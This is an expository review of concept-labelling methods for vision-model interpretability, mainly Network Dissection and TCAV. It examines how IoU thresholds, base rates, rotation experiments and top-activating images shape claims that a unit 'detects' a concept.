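# Concept labels for neurons and directions in vision models: Network Dissection, TCAV and what a label means

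## Units, directions and what a concept label can claim

Concept-based explanation methods describe the inside of a neural network in ordinary words. A researcher attaches a word, such as "lamp" or "striped", to an internal component of an image classifier, usually because the component responds more strongly to pictures that people have labelled with that word. Two methods founded the field. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labelled single components. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which labels weighted combinations of components.

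### From a picture to activations

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels is about 150,000 numbers. The network processes them in layers. Each layer computes new numbers, its activations, from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives one score per class ("kitchen", "ski resort"). Training adjusts the weights in these computations until the right class tends to get the highest score. Nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

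Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. Each filter slides across the previous layer's output, and at every position the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the values they cover and adds the products to get one number. These numbers form a grid called the filter's activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. A filter and its map make up a channel, which counts as one unit even though its response to an image is a grid of numbers. In layers without filters, a unit is a single neuron that outputs one number.

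*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a scene classifier built on VGG-16, a design with 13 convolutional layers. The last of these layers has 512 units, each with a 14 by 14 map, so a single photograph produces just over 100,000 activations in that layer alone. The network sorted new photographs into 365 kinds of scene and got 53.3% right, compared with 0.27% for random guessing.

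Researchers decide whether a unit "fires" on a picture by reducing its activation map to one number, such as the maximum or the average, and comparing that number to a threshold. Network Dissection keeps the map and identifies where in the picture the activation exceeds a threshold.

### Directions and linear classifiers

The activations of a layer can also be read together. Write them as a list, or vector, a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₘ). A direction is a second list of the same length, v = (v₁, v₂, …, vₘ), that holds one weight per activation, and the response of the direction to a picture is the weighted sum v·a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₘaₘ. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Suppose that one unit responds to pale surfaces and another to curved outlines, and that the direction gives each a weight of one half. A white wall with activations (8, 0) then scores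 4, a car tyre with (0, 8) also scores 4, and a lampshade with (8, 8) scores 8. With a threshold of 6 the direction picks out pale curved things, which neither unit does alone. (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count directions as units too, since both turn a picture into one number. It is easier to follow the older literature with the two words kept apart.)

People usually find the weights by training a linear classifier on the activations of pictures with some property and pictures without it. Training adjusts the weights v and a constant b to make v·a + b positive for the first group and negative for the second, where a is a picture's activations. This defines a flat boundary between the two groups, and v is the direction at right angles to it. TCAV uses v as the direction for the concept. The boundary seldom separates the groups perfectly, and *Explaining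 Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual accuracy of such classifiers at 80 to 95%.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, call these classifiers probes and compare them to thermometers, because a probe measures the network without changing it. They trained probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a classifier for the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet collection. The probes misclassified 94% of the pictures near the input and 31% near the output. The error fell almost without interruption in between, which suggests that the class becomes easier for a linear classifier to identify in deeper layers.

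A probe's success doesn't by itself show that the network has learned anything, though. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that still had random weights. A probe can succeed because the information was already in the picture and the layer happened to put it in a form the probe could use.

### Why anyone wants words for these parts

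One reason to test a model for concepts is to audit it. Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used classifiers of the time, for concepts that appear nowhere among their class labels. They found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron", and confirmed an earlier report that tied "ping-pong ball" to people of one race. These associations could not have been found from accuracy figures. They also used the test to debug a model that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina. The model often rated mild cases as moderate, and its score for "mild" was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the more severe grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance.

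The older tool for such questions is the saliency map, or attribution map, which colours each pixel of a picture according to how much the class score depends on it. It locates the decisive evidence without identifying which feature matters there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a model that estimates age from faces. For a small child, an adult in the late twenties and a person over sixty, the map highlights the same region around the eyes. Large irises, visible eyebrows and wrinkles all occur in that region, and the map does not distinguish them. In a picture of a woodpecker, the map marks the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but does not show whether colour or shape was decisive. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still lists this as the basic limit of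 the technique, since people have to guess which feature the highlighted region contributed.

People can misjudge what a network relies on when they read its saliency maps. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with a caption printed into the image, then tested them on pictures without captions to determine whether each network relied on the photograph or the caption. When 50 people were shown saliency maps for these networks, they identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. That task was artificial and used only two kinds of map. In larger experiments with 1,150 participants, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) found that how much attribution methods helped people varied widely between three real-world scenarios. So saliency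 maps are sometimes useful, but they leave a real gap that concept labels are meant to fill.

### Hits, misses and base rates

To find out what a unit or direction responds to, a researcher runs the trained network on a probe dataset, which is a set of images labeled with the concepts they show. These are usually not the images the network was trained on. For a direction, the dataset often consists of a few dozen or a few hundred examples of the concept, plus random images for comparison.

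If 50 photographs in a dataset of 1,000 photographs of rooms show a lamp, the base rate of lamps is 5%. Suppose a unit fires on 60 of the photographs, and 40 of these show a lamp. Its precision, the share of the photographs it fires on that show the concept, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of the photographs showing the concept that it fires on, is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

In another set of 1,000 photographs, only 5 show a lamp. The same unit still fires on 80% of the pictures with lamps and about 2% of those without, which comes to 4 pictures with lamps and 21 without. Recall is still 80%, but precision has dropped to 16%, even though the network hasn't changed. Precision figures therefore mean little without the base rate.

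Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label as a prediction of when the unit fires, so they call "precision" what this report calls recall, and call "recall" what it calls precision. Their example shows why both measures are needed. A unit fires on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. In this report's terms, the label "animal" has perfect precision, because every response falls on an animal, but a recall of one half. The label "dog" has perfect recall but a precision of two thirds. Of the three labels, only "pet" has both perfect precision and perfect recall.

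### Four claims in one label

Someone who says "this unit is a lamp unit" can be making at least four claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next. Suppose the unit in the example fires on both lampshades and white ellipses, so the 20 photographs without lamps on which it fired show plates and washbasins seen at an angle.

The weakest claim is association, meaning that the unit responds more where lamps are present in the probe pictures. Comparing its responses with and without lamps is enough to test this, and the example unit passes easily, with 80% against 2%. Detection is a stronger claim, that the unit responds to most lamps and little else, including in new pictures. A unit can pass the first test and fail the second if it is run on 1,000 photographs of kitchens, of which 10 show a lamp and many show crockery. If it fires on 8 of the photographs with lamps and on 192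 of the others, which show plates and bowls, it still favours lamps (80% against 19%), but its precision is 4%, since 8 of the 200 photographs it fires on show a lamp. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) re-examined real units that earlier work had labelled as object detectors, and one of them showed this pattern. Its mean activation was 74.9 on pictures of its class and 20.0 on the rest, but its precision was 0.05.

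Evidence that a unit detects a concept has to come from pictures that weren't used to choose its label. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used ImageNet pictures to test a unit labelled "airplane" in their scene classifier. A simple threshold on the unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy. This figure gives the two groups equal weight, so it doesn't account for how common airplanes are. People still label single neurons, and the tests have become more varied. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses an image generator to make pictures from the label, then checks whether the neuron responds more to them than to random pictures. It also includes a test on real pictures.

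If the pictures of interest are all bedrooms and hotel rooms, where nearly every white ellipse is a lampshade, the unit can pass the detection test. The detection claim then holds for pictures of that kind, but the network may still not use the unit's output. Later layers may give the unit almost no weight, or may get the same information from other units. The use claim is that the model's output depends on lamps through this unit. The evidence for it comes from setting the unit to zero, leaving everything else alone and checking whether the scores change. A change shows only that the scores depend on the unit, so one must also show that lamps are what activate the unit in these pictures.

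Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, makes the same point about language models. A successful probe shows that activations correlate with a property, but not that the model uses the property to make its prediction. For image classifiers, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. Overall accuracy can hide serious damage to a single class, so Bau and colleagues later measured the effect class by class. The issue remains with newer methods, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still ask researchers to consider carefully what they may conclude from the presence of information in a network.

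The last claim, the meaning claim, is that the unit stands for lamps and not merely for something that accompanies them. Suppose the network does rely on the unit, so that removing the lamp from a bedroom photograph stops the unit from firing and lowers the score for "bedroom". The use claim then holds. But suppose also that hanging a white plate on the wall makes the unit fire and raises the score again, while the unit doesn't fire if a black cube that gives light replaces the lamp. "Pale ellipse" then looks like the better description, and lamps affect the score by being pale ellipses. The natural evidence for testing a meaning claim is pictures that show the concept without its usual companions, or the companions without the concept. Such pictures may not settle the matter, since one also needs a view of what makes a unit stand for one thing rather than another. Bau and colleagues reported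 a similar case in 2017. One of the units they matched to concepts in networks trained on scenes fired on both jets and white ellipsoids.

The four claims also do not strictly build on one another. The unit in the kitchens is a bad detector, but the network may still depend on it heavily.

### What the methods take for granted

Network Dissection and TCAV, like most of their successors, assume that the right concept is among the available labels. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Network Dissection is only as good as its dataset, so a unit that matches a concept missing from the labels scores badly. In other cases a related word replaces one that is missing or scores lower. For one unit of a scene classifier (AlexNet, 2017), human annotators wrote "windows" and the method chose "chequered". If nobody has labelled pale ellipses, the unit in the example cannot get that label and may well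 be labelled "lamp" instead.

They also assume that the example pictures show only the concept. Photographs of lamps often also show bedside tables and dim rooms, and a linear classifier will use whatever separates the two groups of pictures. Nicolson and colleagues point out that anyone who names a direction after its example set implicitly assumes the name fully and accurately describes what the direction encodes, when a direction labelled "striped" may also encode "red".

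Concept labels rest on the assumption that one unit or one direction carries the concept. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reports six lamp units in an AlexNet-type scene classifier, each tuned to a particular type of lamp. Any one of the six, tested as "the lamp unit", would miss most lamps, although the layer as a whole might miss few.

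## How Network Dissection names a unit

To name a unit, Network Dissection runs a trained network on a large set of pictures in which people have outlined and labelled areas. It marks the areas of each picture where the unit's activation is unusually high, then names the unit after the label whose outlined areas overlap most with the marked ones. The network needs no further training.

### The pictures and their labels

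Bau and colleagues built the probe dataset, Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), by combining five older collections. ADE supplies scenes, objects and object parts, Pascal-Context adds more objects, and Pascal-Part adds more parts. The materials come from OpenSurfaces and the textures, such as "paisley" and "honeycombed", from the Describable Textures Dataset. A program then gives every pixel one of eleven common colour names, based on earlier work on how people perceive colours.

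| Category | Labels | Average pictures per label | A label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole picture |
| Object | 584 | 491 | single pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | single pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | single pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole picture |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | single pixels |

A pixel can have several labels at once. A black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". To combine the five vocabularies, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms so that each label corresponds to one English word, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They kept only labels with at least 10 pictures.

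*Network Dissection* gives the number of concepts as 1,197, but the six categories in its table add up to 1,376. The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), prints the same table and total without explaining the difference. Probably some words are counted in two categories. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) counts 682 Broden concepts with pixel-level labels, where the table has 861. The surplus is again 179, so it must lie among the categories with pixel-level labels, which are objects, parts, materials and colours. In the code that Bau and colleagues released, the program that reads ADE adds a suffix to the names of scenes and colours but takes objects and parts from a single list. A word that names both an object and a part would then be one concept counted in two rows of the table, which fits the numbers,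 though the code doesn't prove that this caused the surplus.

### From activation map to label

The procedure for a unit k has six steps:

1. Run the network on every Broden picture x and store the unit's activation map Aₖ(x).
2. Pool the values of all these maps and find the threshold Tₖ that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all locations, so that P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005. Every unit gets its own threshold, because some units have much larger activations than others.
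3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label masks, filling in the new positions by interpolating between neighbouring values.
4. Turn the enlarged map into a mask Mₖ(x) that is 1 where the activation reaches Tₖ and 0 elsewhere.
5. For every concept c, compare this mask with the mask L꜀(x) of the pixels that carry the label. The score is the intersection over union, IoU = Σ|Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ|Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|, where the vertical bars count pixels and both sums run over the pictures in the dataset.
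6. Keep the concept with the highest IoU as the unit's label, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

In a layer with 14 by 14 maps, 0.5% of the locations is about one per picture on average. A selective unit will exceed its threshold at many locations in a few pictures and at none in most of the others.

Suppose the dataset for the unit from the previous section, which responds to lampshades and other pale ellipses, consists of three pictures. In a bedroom with a lamp, the unit's mask covers 600 pixels, 400 of them on the lamp. In a kitchen without a lamp, it covers 300 pixels, 100 of them on a plate. In a study with a black desk lamp, the unit stays below its threshold everywhere. The mask covers 900 pixels in total. The two lamps take up 1,500 pixels between them, and the plate takes up 250. White surfaces cover much of these rooms, and 800 of the mask's 900 pixels lie on them.

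| Label | Pixels with the label | Overlap with the unit's mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 1,500 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| white | 6,500 | 800 | 6,600 | 0.12 |
| plate | 250 | 100 | 1,050 | 0.10 |

All three labels pass the 0.04 threshold, and the unit is named "lamp" because that label has the highest IoU, although 89% of the unit's mask is white and only 44% is lamp. "White" has a lower IoU because so much white lies outside the mask. IoU falls both when pixels in the mask lack the label and when pixels with the label lie outside the mask, so the concept with the highest IoU tends to cover about as much area as the mask.

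The 0.5% cut in step 2 therefore affects which label a unit gets. The unit's mask covers roughly 0.5% of the total area of the pictures, whatever the unit responds to. If a colour covers 10% of that area, its IoU with the unit can't be much higher than 0.005/0.10 = 0.05, even when the whole mask has that colour. Zhou and colleagues tried cuts from 0.25% to 4% of locations on an AlexNet trained on scenes. Tighter cuts removed some objects from the labels, while looser cuts gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. Two units labelled "painting" and "horse" at 0.5% both became "brown" when the cut was loose enough. They chose the tight 0.5% cut because they wanted to find fine-grained preferences. Both labels fit a unit like the second one, "horse" at its highest activations and "brown" over a wider range.

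For each concept, the sums in step 5 include only pictures with at least one label of the same category, because not every picture has labels of every kind. Close-ups from the texture collection, for instance, have no object labels, so firing strongly on their honeycomb patterns doesn't lower a unit's score for "lamp".

MIT CSAIL, where Bau and Zhou worked, has published the labels of all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, at one point in its training on scenes. Of these, 102 units pass the IoU threshold of 0.04, covering 64 concepts. The best match is a "car" unit with an IoU of 0.19, and only 16 units reach 0.10. At least another 16 have scores that round to 0.04 but fall just short, including the layer's only "lamp" unit. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order in which the networks rank.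 This supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit deserves its label. At an IoU of 0.04, the two masks overlap on only 4% of the area they cover together.

Network Dissection can miss a unit's real preference when the label for it is missing, such as one for the corner of a room. The journal version also mentions units that respond to something narrower than any label. A unit for the legs of wooden stools would get a low IoU for "chair" because most of every chair lies outside its mask. Enlarging the map can also shift the mask by a few pixels, which matters most for small objects.

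### What people thought of the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels by having people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, judge them. The labels were for units in an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. This network has five convolutional layers, from conv1, nearest the input image, to conv5. For comparison, they used descriptions that people had written for the 2014 study with the six lamp units. Three people had each described every unit in a short phrase and stated how confident they were. According to Zhou and colleagues, the most common phrase became the unit's human label, or the most confident one if all three disagreed. Other raters then confirmed or rejected the label, and only units with a confirmed label counted as interpretable.

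For each interpretable unit, raters looked at 15 images with highlights on the regions that activated the unit most. They answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of these regions, without knowing if a person or the algorithm had supplied it.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human labels judged descriptive | Automatic labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
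| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, 71% of 194 units is about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. The percentages exclude the other 62 units because raters had not agreed on what they responded to. According to Bau and colleagues, the figure at conv1 is low because units this early in the network respond to simple shapes and textures, and Broden's words for colours and textures fit only a minority of them.

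The journal version also divides the results by category, which shows large differences within conv5. Raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for the 114 object units, against 90% of the human ones. For the 21 scene units, the algorithm did slightly better than people, at 86% against 81%. But for the 23 texture units, raters accepted only 39% of the automatic labels, against 96% of the human ones. The algorithm seems to choose badly among texture words, even where people have no trouble describing what they see. Some of its errors are understandable. For example, it labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", which Broden has no label for.

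Raters saw only the images that activated a unit most strongly. Their approval is evidence that the label fits those images, so it supports the label's precision only at the very top of the activation range. Raters could not see the lamps that a "lamp" unit missed, or the things that activated it a little less strongly.

### Layers, architectures and training tasks

Bau and colleagues compare whole networks by counting unique detectors, which are the different concepts that at least one unit in a layer matches with an IoU above 0.04. Six "grass" units count as one unique detector. All the networks compared are from 2017 or earlier.

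In AlexNets trained on scenes or on ImageNet objects, colours and textures dominate conv1 and conv2, while objects and parts become more common towards conv5. MIT CSAIL reports that in one conv3 layer, 101 of 384 units pass the threshold and cover 38 concepts. About as many units pass in the conv5 layer above, but they cover far more concepts.

Among architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The journal version adds DenseNet, which ranks second. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that this is because a scene consists of several objects, so detecting them helps a network recognize the scene. The ranking of architectures is harder to interpret because the layers differ in size. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048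 units and AlexNet's has 256, and a larger layer has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and when they divide the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG comes first. Tripling AlexNet's conv5 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but a further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

The training task also had a large effect. Bau and colleagues examined AlexNets that had learned without human labels, for example by restoring the colours of grey pictures or by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These self-supervised networks contained many texture detectors but few object detectors. In the listings by MIT CSAIL, the network trained on sound has 48 units that cover 21 concepts. The one trained to predict the camera's own movement has 37 units that cover 13 concepts, and several of those units detect the texture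 "veined". The network that learned to restore colours had almost no colour detectors, since it never received colours as input. Bau and colleagues take this as evidence that units come to represent whatever the task requires. Consistent with this, a ResNet-18 that Zhou and colleagues trained to caption pictures developed many object detectors, although nobody had given it a list of objects.

Labels change during training. Object and part detectors began to appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps, and the same units had not gone through an earlier phase of detecting textures. MIT CSAIL's listing for an early snapshot has 88 conv5 units above the threshold and 29 concepts, while the later listing has 102 units and more than twice as many concepts. Zhou and colleagues also found that the unit that ended up as "car", with the highest score in the layer, detected roads first, as did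 a unit that ended up as "airplane". When they trained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet further on scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their labels and 117 changed. One that had responded to white dogs became a waterfall unit. Of those that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, and only 13 to a similar type of object. Units therefore seem to respond partly to visual form that stays the same when their labels change, which is a reason to be careful with labels that sound like categories of things.

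When Bau and colleagues used the last layers of different networks to recognise human actions, networks with more object detectors tended to do better. But the best result came from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which has fewer object detectors than the same design trained on scenes.

### Do the labels belong to units or to directions?

All these counts are based on the assumption that units are the right things to label. There are two possible explanations for why so many units are interpretable. Most directions in a layer may correspond to some concept, and units may do so merely because they are directions, in which case there is no particular reason to study single units. Or such directions may be rare, and training may have aligned concepts with individual units. Bau and colleagues treated the first explanation as the default because Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that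 they found no difference between single units and random combinations of units.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer. Suppose a layer has only two units, one for cars with activation a₁ and one for beds with activation a₂. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with r₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and r₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2. The first new unit responds to both cars and beds. The rotation loses no information, since a₁ = (r₁ − r₂)/√2 and a₂ = (r₁ + r₂)/√2. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205, then ran Network Dissection on the new units r = Qa. Q is a 256 by 256 matrix that changes the axes but preserves all lengths and angles. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones, with weights typically about 1/16 in magnitude.

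The rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. If most directions corresponded to concepts, it should have replaced the old concepts with about as many new ones. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which increased with the angle. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on scenes and ten times on one trained on ImageNet, and both networks lost a large share of their detectors.

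The rotated layer is as good for classification as the original one, because a network that undoes the rotation and then continues as before gives exactly the same outputs. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether later layers could learn to use the rotated activations directly. They froze the lower part of an AlexNet and retrained the upper part from scratch. Accuracy on 365 kinds of scene was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network therefore doesn't need interpretable units to classify well.

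Some labels are more likely than others to remain after rotation. In an MIT CSAIL listing for what appears to be a fully rotated conv4 layer, 49 of 384 units still pass the threshold. They cover just 17 concepts, and at least 11 of the units are labeled "grid". Perhaps a picture filled with one repeating pattern activates many units at once, so that mixing the units doesn't hide it.

The disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues may be due to different methods of inspection. In the rotated layer, Zhou and colleagues found a combination of units for "head" whose top pictures looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's. Someone who saw only the top pictures would have judged the two equally good.

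Units probably have a special role because AlexNet sets negative activations to zero separately for each unit. Doing the same along rotated axes would give a different result, so training somewhat favors keeping useful distinctions on the original axes. Transformers, which have since replaced convolutional networks in many vision systems, apply a unit-by-unit step like this to only some of their activations, and the AlexNet result may not hold for the others.

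Bau and colleagues connect the rotation experiment with another finding. They trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which speeds up training by rescaling each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread. This network classified slightly better than the baseline, at 50.5% against 50.0%, but had far fewer unique detectors. They guess that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, but they did not test this. It can't be a complete explanation, because ResNet and DenseNet use batch normalisation throughout and still had the highest numbers of unique detectors, even if the size of their layers accounts for part of that.

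### Concepts spread over several units

The rotation experiment compares units only with random directions, so a concept could still have a better direction than its unit, one that a random rotation is very unlikely to hit. Bau and colleagues expected this, citing earlier work in which concepts often matched a combination of several units. They describe their method as a measure of how much a layer separates concepts, but caution on the project's website that it is not yet fully understood whether interpretable units are evidence of such separation.

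Fong and Vedaldi learned a direction for each Broden concept, with one weight per filter, so that the weighted combination of the layer's activation maps would pick out the concept. They compared each combination with the best single filter. At conv5, the combination did at least as well for 75.7% of concepts at marking the right pixels, and for 88.1% at deciding whether an image shows the concept. They also found that one filter often contributes to several concepts. They argue that looking at a filter's most extreme responses favours cases that are easy to interpret but not typical of the layer.

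These percentages include ties, so we can't tell from them how often the combination was strictly better. The combination also has a built-in advantage, because a single filter is a special case of it. With perfect learning it could never do worse, but it did for about a quarter of the concepts in the pixel task, so learning sometimes failed. In their supplement, Fong and Vedaldi discuss "bottle" and "chair", for which adding filters lowered the score. They attribute this to overfitting and to the pictures of these objects coming from more than one of Broden's source collections.

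The weights are also learned from the labels, which makes the result harder to interpret. Network Dissection only picks the best of some 1,200 words for a unit that already exists, whereas Fong and Vedaldi fit a new direction to each word. Like the probes on random layers, such a fit can succeed by using information that was already in the picture. The comparison is therefore good evidence that information about most concepts is spread over several filters, but weaker evidence that the network itself combines those filters as the fitted direction does.

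The spread has limits, though. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) calls the one-filter approach naive and reports that Fong and Vedaldi recommend 16 filters as the best number for explaining object concepts. But 16 is a small part of a layer with 256 filters, and the result is compatible with the rotation experiment. If a concept depends mainly on a few units, a random mix of all 256 will nearly always miss it, while the best single unit will capture part of it. We would expect such a layer to contain specialised units like the six lamp units from 2014.

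## Whether a labelled unit detects its concept

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU between its mask and the concept exceeds 0.04. This threshold is much too low to show that the unit detects the concept, since a unit can pass it with a precision below 10% or a recall below 5%.

### What an IoU of 0.04 permits

Let A be the share of the image area that the unit's mask covers, C the share that the concept covers, and I the share where the two overlap. Precision is I/A, recall is I/C, and IoU = I/(A + C − I). Solving for the overlap gives I = IoU × (A + C)/(1 + IoU).

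Network Dissection's cut sets A at about 0.5%. If the concept covers 2% of the area, a unit that just reaches 0.04 has an overlap of 0.04 × 2.5%/1.04 = 0.096%. Its precision is 0.096/0.5, or 19%, and its recall is 0.096/2, or 5%. About four fifths of the mask lies on other things, and the unit misses 95% of the concept's area. For other sizes of concept the figures are:

| Area covered by the concept | Precision at IoU 0.04 | Recall at IoU 0.04 | Highest possible IoU |
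|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4% | 100% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 23% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 8% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 19% | 5% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 42% | 4% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4% | 0.04 |

No unit can meet the IoU threshold for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the area, even if every pixel of its mask lies on the concept, or for one that covers less than 0.02%, even if the mask includes all of it. The best unit in the AlexNet listing is labelled "car" and has an IoU of 0.19. If cars covered 2% of the area, this unit would have a precision of 80% and a recall of 20%, and its IoU would not be far below the maximum possible value of 0.25.

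The threshold works much better as a test of association. A randomly placed mask would have a precision of C, and any unit that passes has a precision at least eight times that.

These figures are simplified, because Network Dissection sums only over pictures with at least one label in the concept's category. A and C are therefore shares of the area of those pictures, and A can be far from 0.5%. For example, texture pictures make up about a tenth of Broden, so a unit that fires only on textures would cover about 5% of their area. If a texture fills 2% of the total area of the texture pictures, an IoU of 0.04 would mean a precision of 5% and a recall of 13%.

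Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the published results unimpressive. The best example units reach an IoU of about 30%, and only a small fraction of the units in ResNet exceed 4% for any concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while up to 37 ResNet units match "airplane". He also objects that Bau and colleagues did not explain why they chose the 4% threshold.

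The 30% figure is less damaging than it sounds. For a concept that covers 1% of the area, it would mean a precision of 69% and a recall of 35%, when the strict activation threshold already limits recall to 50%. The other figures are harder to dismiss because they count passes at a very lenient pass mark, and a stricter one would make them even smaller.

### Units that earlier work called object detectors

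Zhou and colleagues called units in a scene classifier "object detectors" in 2014, before Network Dissection. They had people describe the 60 images that activated a unit most, and counted the unit as a detector if more than 75% of these images showed the same thing. One "lamp" unit scored 84%.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues tested whether units called object detectors really detect objects. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the 721,536 pictures that it classified correctly. They sampled 5,210 units from the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it, fc6 and fc7. Different measures of selectivity gave very different results for the same units. One example is a unit in fc6 that responds most strongly to Monarch butterflies.

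| Measure | Definition | Value for the butterfly unit |
|---|---|---|
| Top-60 precision | Share of the 60 most activating images that belong to one class | 0.98 |
| Mean selectivity | Difference between the mean activation for the class and for all other images, divided by their sum | 0.92 |
| Top-60 recall | Share of the class that is among those 60 images | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | Highest value, over all thresholds, of recall plus the share of other images below the threshold, minus 1 | 0.82 |

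By the 2014 criterion, this unit is a butterfly detector because 59 of its top 60 images show Monarchs. But the dataset contains 1,241 pictures of Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only the top 60 images misses 95% of them, and the unit's activation is zero for 72. Mean selectivity can also mislead. A value of 0.9 means that the unit's average activation for the class is 19 times its average for everything else. A unit that is inactive on nearly all pictures can reach this value by responding to a minority of the class. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined had a mean selectivity above 0.9.

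A lower threshold finds more butterflies but also admits more pictures of other things. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold with the highest informedness, over 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs. This figure depends heavily on the base rate, since only 0.17% of the images show Monarchs. An informedness of 0.82 could come from responding to 90% of the Monarchs and 8% of the other pictures. The unit would then respond to about 1,120 butterflies and 57,600 other pictures, so 98% of its responses would be wrong. (The published counts don't quite allow 99%, but the difference is small.) If half the pictures showed Monarchs, the same unit would have a precision of 92% at the same threshold.

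Another of their measures is the share of a class's pictures that activate the unit more than any picture outside the class does. The highest value they found was 8%, for a different Monarch unit. The test is severe because one odd picture among 720,000 can ruin the score. However, the pattern was similar when they allowed 5% of the pictures above the threshold to come from outside the class.

They also examined three units that Network Dissection had matched to "bus" with the highest IoU, two from GoogLeNets and one from a VGG-16. On average, all three responded more to buses than to other things. None reached a top-60 precision of 0.75, and the first scored zero.

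These results may understate how well units detect concepts, because ImageNet gives each picture only one label and its classes are narrow. A street scene with a bus in it may count as an error for a bus detector, and a perfect dog detector would score badly for each of the more than one hundred dog breeds. Gale and colleagues found a unit in the last convolutional layer that had its highest mean activation for the class "monitor", even though the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever and the images generated to activate it looked like dogs to people. They have strong evidence that no unit in this AlexNet detects an ImageNet class, but weaker evidence against units that detect broader or smaller things, such as dogs or wheels.

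The dispute is partly about what "detector" means. Gale and colleagues concede that one could reserve the word for perfect units, or accept any unit with a threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. Even this moderate standard requires recall and precision above 50%. Network Dissection's mask covers 0.5% of the area, so for a concept that covers 2%, recall cannot exceed 25% and no unit can meet the standard at that threshold. One would have to try other thresholds to find out whether a unit qualifies.

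### Why the most activating images mislead

More than 120,000 pictures activated the butterfly unit to some degree, and the top 60 are about 0.05% of these. To someone who looks only at the top 60, the unit appears to respond almost exclusively to butterflies. The raters who judged Network Dissection's labels saw even fewer pictures per unit. A unit's top images come from one extreme of its activation range, and they can all show the same concept even when the rest show a mixture.

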